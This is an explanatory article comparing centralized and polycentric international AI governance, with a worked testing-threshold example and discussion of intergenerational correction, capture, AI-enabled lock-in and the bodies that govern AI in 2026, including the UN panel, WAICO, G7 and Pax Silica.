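# Centralized versus polycentric international AI governance

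## The choice between one agency and many overlapping bodies

International AI governance is the effort by states, international organisations and companies to agree on rules for AI that apply across borders. As of late 2026, it has many bodies and no central regulator. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite an inventory of more than a hundred bodies. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes the international response as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding.

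Governments could keep this arrangement or build a stronger central body. In September 2026 more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for compulsory testing of the most capable AI models before release. They also proposed exploring a new international institution that could set standards and help verify that states and companies follow them. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but doubts the institution. Komaitis would rather link many separate centres of expertise, much as the internet's standard-setters and address registries work together without anyone in charge of them all.

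People compare the two arrangements on cost, fairness, speed and other criteria. For rules that may outlive the people who write them, two criteria are especially important: how well later generations could correct the founders' mistakes, and how easily a state or an industry could manipulate the system for its own benefit.

### What the terms mean

A central agency is a single international organisation with authority over most of an issue. A regime is the set of rules, norms and decision procedures that states accept on an issue, whether or not an organisation administers them. The political scientist Stephen Krasner gave the standard definition of a regime in 1982, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use it in their study of AI, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*

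Several international regimes often govern the same issue. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term "regime complex" for this in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), after finding that at least five sets of international agreements dealt with who owns plant genes. They defined it as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Because the institutions are nonhierarchical, states have no agreed ranking to consult when two rules clash, and a decision in one forum does not automatically apply in another. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) and *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) both describe AI governance as a regime complex.

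Fragmentation is the division of an issue among bodies that differ in scope, members and rules, whether or not they coordinate. The word sounds negative, just as "decentralisation" sounds positive, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn that both carry a judgement. Used only as a description, "fragmented" does not imply that the field works well or badly.

Centralisation is a matter of degree, and authority can be centralised for some subjects or functions but not others. World trade is fairly centralised, because the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers most of its common rules. Environmental treaties and AI governance are largely decentralised. A central AI agency might cover only part of the field, such as military uses or the supply of computing power, and leave the rest to other bodies. Or one body might inspect while several write standards.

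Polycentric governance means many independent centres of decision that take account of one another under some shared rules. It is the term people most often confuse with fragmentation. Vincent Ostrom, an American political scientist, brought the idea to the study of government in a 1961 paper with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, about cities whose overlapping local authorities looked chaotic to reformers. *Governing Climate Change Polycentrically* (Jordan, Huitema and colleagues, 2018) quotes the key passage. In it, the centres are formally independent, and they function as a system only to the extent that they take each other into account by competing, making contracts, cooperating, or using some central mechanism to settle disputes.

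In *Polycentricity*, Ostrom (1972) admits that the 1961 paper seriously neglected the general system of rules within which the centres adjust to one another. In a market, for example, each trader decides alone while watching what the others do, but all of them rely on property and contract law, without which they would have little reason to trade. According to the 1961 paper, a polycentric system works well only if its units match the scale of the problems they deal with, cooperate where joint work is beneficial, and have somewhere to take their conflicts.

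A field can be fragmented without being polycentric, as when two AI bodies publish incompatible testing standards and never read each other's results. They start to become polycentric when they exchange accident reports, adjust their own tests in response, and agree on where to take disputes. Jordan and colleagues stress that this coordination comes in degrees, from loose networks that passively share information to formal systems, rather like the European Union, that can impose a common strategy on an unwilling member.

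Theorists have not settled what the shared rules must consist of. Some have in mind informal norms, and others courts and monitoring agencies. The more formal the shared rules become, the more a polycentric arrangement resembles a central one. But no international agency is fully central in Ostrom's sense. He contrasted polycentric order with monocentric order, in which one office has final authority over making, enforcing and changing the law and holds an ultimate monopoly on legitimate force. An international agency has no army, and it depends on states for money and access to their territory.

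### Four steps of correction

Correction capacity is the ability of future people to notice that a rule or institution is wrong and to change or replace it. Losing that ability results in lock-in, where an early choice has become very hard or impossible to undo.

Someone has to notice when a rule is mistaken. This requires information about the rule's effects in practice, and usually a case without the rule for comparison. If everyone follows the rule, there is no such case. It also requires people who can report bad news without suffering for it.

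A veto player is an actor whose consent is needed to change a rule. Each additional veto player makes change harder, especially if that actor benefits from the current rule. Drafters can make change more likely with a sunset clause, which ends a rule or mandate on a set date unless its supporters get agreement to renew it.

Officials who know that a rule is bad tend to keep it when they have no tested alternative ready. They may be right to keep it if having no rule would be worse.

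Finally, inspectors, national legislatures and companies have to carry out the change, and a country that voted for an amendment can still take years to put it into its own law. Speed at one step does not make up for a blockage at another, so a body that spots its errors within months still cannot correct them if its members do not agree on a change.

### Four questions about capture

Capture occurs when a company, industry or state steers a public body away from its purpose and towards the captor's own interests. An arrangement's exposure to capture depends on whom the captor must win over (a majority of members, a technical committee or one official), what resources that would take, who would notice, and who could undo it afterwards.

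The answers differ for companies and for powerful states because they have different kinds of power. Chesterman points out that a small number of companies decide what to build at the frontier of AI, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. States control markets, strategic inputs such as advanced chips, and to a large extent the companies themselves. A company that wants to steer an international body will therefore tend to do so through knowledge, by supplying data and lending experts, and it may later employ the body's officials. It can also choose which bodies to take part in. Cihon and colleagues observed that leading AI firms sat on the expert group of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

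A powerful state can put more direct pressure on an agency than a company can, because it votes, pays a large share of the budget, and can threaten to leave. Conflict-of-interest rules and public funding for independent testing offer some protection against capture by companies, but they do little against a government that holds a veto. The two kinds of capture overlap when a government promotes its own industry's interests within the agency.

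To show that a body has been captured, a critic has to show that somebody's influence moved it away from its purpose, which is harder than showing that somebody gained. A state arguing openly for its interests is not capture, because members of international organisations normally do this. A standard set too low does not prove capture either, because the committee may have been mistaken.

### An invented case: the testing rule

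Suppose that in 2027 governments require developers to safety-test any AI model before release if training it took more than a fixed amount of computation. The drafters choose that threshold because, at the time, only very large training runs produce models that worry them. By 2037, better methods can produce dangerous models with far less computation. Models far below the threshold can guide an amateur through breaking into a city's water system, and nobody tests them. Meanwhile, hospitals wait months for large models that pose no such danger, because the rule still requires testing them.

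Suppose first that a central agency with 150 member states is in charge of the rule. Changing the threshold takes two-thirds of the votes plus the consent of the five states with the largest AI industries. The agency holds every test report in the world, so it would notice a fault that appeared once in each of twenty countries sooner than anyone else. But this error concerns models that the agency never sees. Every country follows the same rule, so nobody can point to one where a different rule works better. The staff have also spent ten years enforcing the threshold. Ostrom expected subordinates in a command structure to bias the information they pass up in order to please their superiors, and central decision makers to become overloaded. If an analyst writes in 2033 that the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, two managers may soften the sentence before it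 reaches the director.

Suppose the finding becomes public anyway, in 2037. One of the five states whose consent is needed has an industry that sells small models, and it refuses to approve a new rule. With a sunset clause, blocking the new rule would leave no rule at all once the old one expired, which might persuade the state to negotiate or might be what it wants. The agency also has no substitute ready, because nobody has tried one, and its technical committee asks for three years of trials. Once the vote passes, the new rule takes effect quickly, on the same date in every member state, and a developer can avoid it only by moving to a country outside the agency.

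Four bodies could instead divide the same job: a regional union with binding law, a club of rich democracies, an organisation open to every state, and a technical standards committee on which companies hold most of the seats. In this example, the last three adopt the threshold in 2027, while the regional union ignores size and tests what models can do.

By 2034 the union has fewer break-ins than its neighbours. Others can learn from this if the field is polycentric, but not if it is only fragmented. If each body counts incidents in its own way and keeps the figures to itself, nobody else can see the difference. If the four have agreed on a common reporting format, an outsider can compare them, although the union's record might be better only because developers release fewer models there. Jordan and colleagues add that people who start a policy experiment often have a stake in its success,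 and that communities may disagree about what counts as working best.

No body in this arrangement has to wait for all the others. The club switches to the union's method within eighteen months, using the union's results since 2027 in place of trials. The open organisation has more trouble because its treaty cites the standards committee's threshold, and the committee will not change it. Raustiala and Victor expected regime complexes to have this problem. Formally changing rules that span several regimes is difficult, since reopening one negotiation often drags in others, so states often work out solutions in practice and revise the texts afterwards. Testers in some member states might start examining small models under a generous reading of the treaty, years before anyone amends it.

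The repair is quick in places but incomplete, because a developer can release a small model from a country that still uses the old threshold, and people everywhere can download it. This is forum shopping, which means choosing whichever of several overlapping bodies is most likely to give the result one wants. If enough developers do it, the corrected rules won't make the union's and the club's own water systems much safer.

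So far the error was an honest one. Suppose instead that a company whose whole business is small models sees the problem coming in 2030 and wants the threshold to stay where it is. Keeping a bad rule takes less influence than making one. At the central agency, the company can block a change by persuading just one of the five states with a veto, and its home government may oblige. If the four separate bodies accept each other's certificates, the company needs to win over only the most lenient one; otherwise, it has to win over every body whose market it cares about. Mutual recognition of certificates is one way for separate bodies to coordinate, but it can make capture easier unless each body may refuse a certificate it distrusts.

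Cihon and colleagues see arguments both ways about how centralization affects the cost of lobbying. Lobbyists have only one place to go if there is a single agency. Lobbying many bodies requires more delegations, but powerful actors can afford to send one to every forum and smaller parties cannot, so a large company may face fewer opponents.

The company also risks being noticed. Journalists and rivals would probably watch a powerful world agency more closely than they would a standards committee. Watching is of limited use without evidence, though, and Komaitis warns that governments risk depending on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. If the agency's only figures on small models come from the company that sells them, outsiders cannot check those figures independently. The regional union runs its own tests, so outsiders could compare the company's figures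 with the union's results if the union publishes them.

To undo the capture, the agency's members would need the same vote that the veto blocks. They could instead leave and found a rival, but that would be hard after ten years of building laboratories around one system. With overlapping bodies, the union and the club could stop honouring the standards committee's certificates without anyone's permission. States could also move rule-making on small models from the committee to another body, which is known as regime shifting. The company's allies can also use regime shifting to take the question to a body that suits them better.

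Several of these answers change if the company is replaced by a powerful government. The government doesn't need lobbyists in the agency because it already has a veto there, and it can also threaten to stop paying its share of the budget if inspectors look too closely at its laboratories. Dividing the work among four bodies removes that single veto. But the government may hold a seat in three of them, and if it also controls the supply of chips, it can use that control to pressure the members of the fourth from outside.

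The veto can preserve a useful threshold as well as an outdated one. In 2037 it lets one state keep a threshold that no longer makes sense. But if the company's allies had persuaded two-thirds of the members in 2030, when the threshold still did some good, to raise it so high that it caught nothing, any of the other four states could have vetoed the change.

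## What later generations are owed when institutions may be wrong

The founders of an international AI body decide how hard it will be for later people to change it. A high bar to change protects bad rules as well as good ones, as the veto did with the testing threshold. Many of the people who will live with the result have no say because they are not yet born. One view is that the founders owe them institutions they can change. The argument for this view and most of the objections to it predate AI.

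### Jefferson and Madison

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind the next. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning they may use it and take its produce but do not own it. He reasoned that a man has no right to leave debts that would use up the produce of his land for several generations, because the land would then belong to the dead. A generation has no more rights than the individuals in it, so it can't do this either.

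Jefferson took the time limit from mortality tables. Half the adults alive on a given day would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, or roughly 19 years. After that, the majority that agreed to a debt no longer exists. Jefferson applied the same limit to constitutions and ordinary laws, and held that enforcing them for longer was an act of force, not of right.

Jefferson thought that letting later generations repeal laws they dislike was a poor substitute for giving laws an expiry date. He argued that people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, bribery corrupts those councils, and every proposal runs into checks. In modern terms, he was worried about veto players and capture. With an expiry date, the people who want to keep a law have to win the vote, rather than those who want to end it. Jefferson had in mind hereditary offices,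 perpetual monopolies and old grants of land to the church, whose holders had strong reasons to block a repeal.

James Madison, who had helped to draft the US Constitution, replied in February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one but doubted that it would work. Some debts benefit later generations. If a country borrows to repel a conquest, its descendants benefit too, and they may need more than 19 years to repay the loan. Madison thought it fair to pass on such debts as long as the heirs receive at least as much as they pay.

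Madison feared that an expiring constitution could leave an interregnum, a gap in which no government has authority. Expiring laws worried him more. Most property rights would lapse with the laws behind them unless legislators renewed them in time. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people who wanted the old rights back would fight those who wanted new ones. Legislators might well miss the date, because the obstacles that block repeal can also block renewal.

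The point about renewal is the strongest in the exchange. When a law is due to expire, its opponents can use factions and vetoes to block its renewal. A government that dislikes a good AI rule could end it by refusing to renew it. States have sometimes removed an expiry date because they feared losing the agreement, as the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did when they extended it indefinitely in 1995. A compulsory review on a fixed date, with the old rule in force until members agree on a new one, would prevent a period with no rule. But defenders of the old rule could then keep it by blocking agreement on a new one, which is the advantage Jefferson wanted to take from them.

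Madison's answer was that people may count as tacitly accepting the laws they inherit if they do not object. Otherwise, even majority rule would not bind anyone who came of age after its adoption. But silence is weak evidence of consent if nobody would have listened to an objection. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, describes an international system for governing advanced AI that is taking shape without substantial African input, whereas Jefferson assumed that a majority of the founding generation had agreed to the laws it passed on.

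### The value of keeping options

*In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989), by the American international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss, sets out what each generation must hand on, and her *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (2008) restates the theory. Adapting a device from the philosopher John Rawls, Brown Weiss imagines a generation that does not know when in history it will live. It would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as every other generation does. She derives three duties from this: to conserve options (the diversity of natural and cultural resources), the quality of the environment, and fair access to both.

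Each generation has a duty to conserve options because nobody can predict what later people will value. It should leave them enough variety to pursue their own aims. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) limits this duty to not "unduly" restricting later options. Brown Weiss, in *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations*, adds that conserving diversity does not mean maximising it. Although a single crop is vulnerable to a change in climate, an ecosystem with as much diversity as possible can become unstable.

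Brown Weiss was writing about natural and cultural resources, and only part of her reasoning applies to regulators. A single global rule does resemble a single crop. But stored seeds do not interfere with each other, whereas conflicting rules for the same company do. Later generations can also usually found a new agency, with some difficulty, but they cannot bring back an extinct plant. Adding more regulatory bodies does not always add options. If three of four bodies copy the same testing threshold and the fourth uses another, there are only two options.

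Economists have a way to put a value on an option. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked it out in 1974 for a piece of wild land that its owner could develop now, later or never. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. Development is irreversible. Nobody yet knows whether the land will be worth more wild or developed, but everyone will know at the start of the second period. A planner who ignores this can only compare the average benefit of each use and pick the higher. A planner who leaves the land alone for now can wait, learn which use is better, and pick that one. The option value is the difference:

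E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

W and D are the second-period benefits of wild and developed land, and E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The difference is never negative, even for a planner who does not mind risk, because choosing after learning cannot do worse on average than choosing before. Waiting may still be the wrong choice, because it gives up whatever development would have earned in the first period.

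The OECD points out that the argument for delay requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, because waiting gains nothing if nobody will know more later.

### A rule that may not fit

Suppose governments adopt an AI rule for two ten-year periods. In each period the rule is worth +5 if it fits the technology and −5 if it doesn't. The founders think it has a 60% chance of fitting, and by the end of the first period everyone knows whether it does.

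If nobody can change the rule, each period is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average, so the two periods are worth 2. If later people can replace a bad rule with one that fits, the first period is still worth 1, but the second is worth 5 for certain, for a total of 6. The gain of 4 is the option value, which is the difference between choosing the second period's rule after learning (5) and choosing it before (1).

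The gain shrinks quickly if later people are less capable than this:

| What later people can do | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the rule is fixed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Replace a bad rule with one that fits | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Abolish a bad rule, but with nothing to replace it | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Replace a bad rule only half the time, because they miss the error or a veto stops them | 1 | 3 | 4 |
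| Pick one of the two rules at random | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The freedom to change is worth half as much if no alternative is ready, or if half of all corrections fail for some other reason.

Most institutions allow change on paper, so the practical obstacles matter more than the legal ones. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of work on national control over AI, proposes two tests. The first is whether evidence of a mistake can reach a body with the power to order a correction. The second is whether there is still an alternative that is feasible technically, contractually and organisationally. A ministry with full legal authority over a service may still be unable to leave its cloud provider without disrupting that service, because it would have to rewrite its software, move its data and retrain its staff. The members of the central testing agency had the same problem with their laboratories.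 Tran also finds that the published indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank mostly don't measure correction or feasible exit, so nobody can yet fill in the table with real numbers.

Bodies that can each change their own rules may also coordinate less well. If the resulting duplicated tests and conflicting certificates cause a loss of 1, the gain from flexibility falls from 4 to 3. Loose coordination might also make an unrecoverable disaster more likely, for instance through forum shopping by the developers of dangerous models. If the disaster would cause a loss of 100, each percentage point of added probability adds an expected loss of 1, so four points cancel the whole gain of 4. If the loss would be 1,000, less than half a point is enough. Over ten periods the gain would grow to 36, but a danger that returned in every period would add up as well, so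 a longer future doesn't settle whether flexibility is better.

### Objections to leaving institutions open

Later people may use their freedom badly. In the example, the founders had a 60% chance of being right, so later people do better than the fixed rule only if they choose correctly more than 60% of the time. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* likewise argues that delay in general helps only if people will be better informed later or if the action itself will become more beneficial.

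Later people will usually be better informed, because they will have seen the rule at work. But their institutions could still be captured, and members of a captured agency might know exactly which models are dangerous and exempt them anyway. Fear of bad successors is therefore a serious reason to entrench a rule. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that leaving the future open can seem reckless to people who fear a fascist takeover. But bad founders have the same reason to entrench their rules, as a fascist regime would if it feared liberal democracy.

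Some entrenched rules protect later people and are harder to argue against. A ban on a weapon that could end civilisation is worth little if any temporary majority can lift it. *Constitutions and Future Generations* (2008) calls constitutional protection a double-edged sword, since guarantees that protect future people can conflict with other concerns for the same people. Gosseries (2014), in *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity*, separates rigidity within a generation from rigidity between generations. The distinction matters because limiting founders' own power to run up burdens for others is quite different from limiting what their successors may decide. Madison wanted to use Jefferson's principle to limit the burdens a generation could leave to others, as a "salutary curb on the living generation".

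The case for entrenchment is strongest for rules that let later generations correct mistakes. For an AI body, these might include a duty to publish test results, a right to withdraw, and a protected budget for monitoring. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) supports protecting the budget because preventive institutions can decline even without open cuts, as forecasters leave organisations that keep interrupting their work. It also warns that values written into governance systems in 2026 could become fixed while people's moral views keep changing. In practice, it will be hard to decide which rules qualify, because any group can present its favourite rule as a protection for future choice.

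Finally, flexibility is worthless after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to use it. The loss of 100 in the example represents such a catastrophe, and it can outweigh any plausible gain from learning. Chatham House, a British policy institute, judges that no existing international institution looks well suited to managing a global AI crisis, which is an argument for a stronger one. But a strong institution could itself be a mistake that nobody can undo, and a rigid rule can also cause catastrophes, as the outdated testing threshold could. The four percentage points would then count against the fixed rule.

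### Lock-in and advanced AI

The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) attribute the instability of past states to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and internal rebellion. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could weaken all four causes.

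Forethought describes how a world government might use AGI to make a constitution permanent. Its leaders would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, build all police and military systems to obey it, and store copies in many places. If later versions drifted as they learned, officials could restart the original to check them. Jefferson assumed, in proposing his 19-year limit, that the people behind a law would die, but an AGI could keep enforcing the law after their deaths.

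A world government would also have no outside competitors. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere.

Dividing power would not prevent lock-in, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), imagine two countries that bind their automated militaries to a treaty they cannot leave, even if both come to regret it. Forethought adds that if defence became much easier than attack, many separate powers could each hold their territory indefinitely. No power could then correct another's mistakes by conquering it.

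Lock-in can also occur while change is still legally possible. Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in once uncertainty about its long-run form has fallen sharply, whether or not anyone could still change it. By this definition, an agency's rule is locked in if all voting members will predictably keep preferring it, even though they could amend it by a simple vote.

Lock-in can also happen gradually. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) hopes to use the same process to keep the future open. A convention of all countries could adopt a constitution for one year, renegotiate it with better information, and continue this way for as long as needed. Jacob Watts, commenting on the proposal,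 objected that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could also gradually lead to lock-in. The sunset dates that some people propose for an AI agency could have the same effect if each renewal lasts longer than the one before.

Much of this concerns what would be possible, and Finnveden and colleagues discuss only briefly how likely anyone is to do it. Their scenario also requires AI systems that reliably keep the goals their makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to build. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could assure other countries that its AI will not be used to override their sovereignty, warns that a method for locking in good principles could also lock in poorly chosen or malicious ones.

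Handing an AI agency's enforcement to machines that nobody can switch off might be a more permanent step than founding the agency. Several separate bodies could also take that step.

### Which mistakes can people undo?

We owe later generations institutions they can change, but this duty favours neither one agency nor many until we know which mistakes can be undone. The central agency in the testing case was hard to correct because of a veto, but a central agency with open records and a simple amendment procedure could be easier to correct than ten bodies whose treaties cite one another.

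There is a good case for variety and easy replacement where people can reverse a mistake without too much difficulty or harm, because a bad rule does limited damage and its failure teaches something. Preventing a mistake matters more than learning from it when reversal is impossible or too harmful, so a common rule that is hard to repeal may then be worth its rigidity. Governments that delay the choice may also have fewer options later, because, as *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* warns, deployment patterns, infrastructure and governance arrangements become difficult to reverse once established.

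A single rule can involve both reversible and irreversible mistakes. If a faulty testing threshold allowed a dangerous model to be released, governments could correct the threshold within a year, but they could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

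## The international bodies that govern AI in 2026

No international body in 2026 could set a testing threshold for the whole world. Most study AI, discuss it, or publish principles that states are free to ignore. Exceptions include the European Union, whose AI Act binds companies that sell in the EU, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, which has drawn up a treaty on AI for any state that chooses to ratify it.

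Most of these bodies have little formal power, so their members can change them easily. Since 2023, governments have renamed, postponed or neglected several AI initiatives, often without needing anyone else's consent. This makes it easy to fix mistakes but also to abandon useful work.

### The United Nations

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in one resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss policy and look for common positions. Pan (2025), in *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*, reported support from several sides. Iraq, speaking for China and a large group of developing countries, wanted those countries to take a full part in shaping the rules. Denmark, speaking for the EU, expected the new bodies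 to spread knowledge and help poorer UN members.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) calls it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. In more than 1,500 written submissions made before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to develop and use AI, while most other groups ranked safety first. Given this disagreement, anyone who claims that a company or state has steered the Dialogue away from its purpose will have to specify which purpose they mean.

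The scientific panel presented its first annual report at the same meeting. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations, because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report does not establish the panel's independence.

The panel could help people notice when a rule is wrong, since one of the briefs it plans to publish between annual reports will look at how well governance instruments work. But an annual report is slow for this technology. The panel estimated that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, which means it grows between three and eight times from one report to the next. The panel also warned that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act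 on it.

It is also uncertain who will receive the panel's evidence. The panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly renews the Dialogue, the panel will continue after the forum it reports to has ended. A majority of the Assembly could renew it, so no single state has a veto. But the Dialogue's opponents only have to wait for its mandate to expire, which is the weakness Madison saw in expiry dates.

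Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of off-the-record policy discussions, disagreed about the Dialogue's Geneva session. Some saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and doubted the Dialogue's future because the UN was changing its leadership and the major powers were at odds.

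An older set of UN talks has tried to write limits on autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the subject in 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman describes its progress as halting at best, because governments still disagree over what counts as a "lethal autonomous weapon system" and as "meaningful human control". The states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments, and because the group works by consensus, any of them can block an agreement.

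### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, the first members included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more states that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 9 November there were 38 founding members. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported that day that China had been the first to ratify the agreement and that preparations to set up the organisation were still under way.

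*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the UN Charter and seeks to make AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, the telecommunications body of the post-Soviet states, WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source software. China also wants it to concentrate on practical help for the Global South. These aims and functions do not give WAICO authority over most of AI governance, so it is not a central agency.

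The ministry's summary of the agreement covers WAICO's legal status, aims and seat, but not how members vote, amend the agreement or leave. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Its one-sentence decision, printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), does not set out these rules either.

WAICO's ability to correct a bad standard would depend heavily on its voting rule. If amendments require unanimity, any of its 38 members could block one. If a simple majority is enough, any 20 members could change the rules for the other 18. A member that cannot get a bad standard changed may still be able to leave, provided its own industry has not come to depend on the standard.

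UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI initiative that China launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same speech he warned against leaving AI to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

### Clubs of states

Richer countries do much of their work on AI in smaller groups. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and the G20, a group of large economies, based its own principles on them that year. OECD members made a routine update to their non-binding text in 2024, which did not by itself change the G20's principles.

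The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies can report on how they follow the code, and officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026. A month later, the G7 leaders met at Évian in France and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Tanner and colleagues note that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process.

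The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The preamble bases cooperation on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and invites non-member states that share these values to take part (Council of Europe, 2024).

Governments also cooperate through AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test AI models. Several countries founded one after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the United States launched an international network of them in 2024. The institutes can compare testing methods, but the network has no power to keep a model off the market.

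Pax Silica is a newer group, led by the US State Department, that aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, other AI equipment and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24.

A declaration like this is easy to leave, but the group's practical projects might not be. Tanner and colleagues describe a planned system for certifying the origin of chips and minerals and speeding up their shipment. It will connect to the software that customs offices, ports and shippers already use, starting with a pilot in Panama and, if that succeeds, expanding to other members. A country that rebuilt its customs procedures around the system could find it expensive to leave, even though it signed nothing binding. Tran found that ministries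 have the same problem with their cloud providers.

The American and Chinese groups overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. A country in this position can compare what each side offers and deal with either without waiting for the other's approval.

### Two attempts to map the field

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg conducted the largest survey of these bodies, coding the features of more than a hundred institutions. According to a summary by Guey and colleagues, the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe, and is only weakly specialised, so many bodies do similar work. This overlap leaves more room for forum shopping, but it can also allow one body to take over if another fails. The survey mostly measured how the institutions relate to each other, and it ended before the newest ones appeared.

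Guey and colleagues took a smaller sample and asked what each body stands for. They chose fifteen prominent instruments and institutions, from Western clubs to UN agencies, regional groups of developing countries and Chinese initiatives. For each they read a public founding document and recorded who may join. They then scored how much the document emphasised certain principles, giving each a 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores into an index:

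orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score indicates more emphasis on sovereignty and development, and a negative one more emphasis on rights and safety. A separate score from 0 to 5 counts how much formal machinery the body has, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Eight of the fifteen cases came out as follows:

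| Instrument or body | Who may join | Orientation | Formal machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| OECD AI Principles | States with certain capabilities | −1.0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 3 |
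| G7 Hiroshima Process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because no established body is both open to any state and centred on development. None of the eight Western-led instruments in their sample centred on development, while six of the other seven did.

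The gap is less clear than Guey and colleagues suggest. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so a document that fully emphasised all five would score +1, not 0. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to every state, scores +1, and China's 2023 initiative scores +1.5. Whether WAICO's position was empty depends on where one draws the line between these two. Guey and colleagues did not test whether other people would give the documents the same scores. They also acknowledge that they compared WAICO's founding statement with treaties and laws that governments had already negotiated in detail.

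They did the coding before the signing in July 2026. At that point WAICO had little more than a name, a host city and a purpose. It now has a founding agreement and a list of members, so its score of 1 for formal machinery would probably rise. They also made three predictions that we can now begin to check. As they expected, the membership leans towards developing countries, and the ministry's account mentions no political test for entry. They also predicted little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

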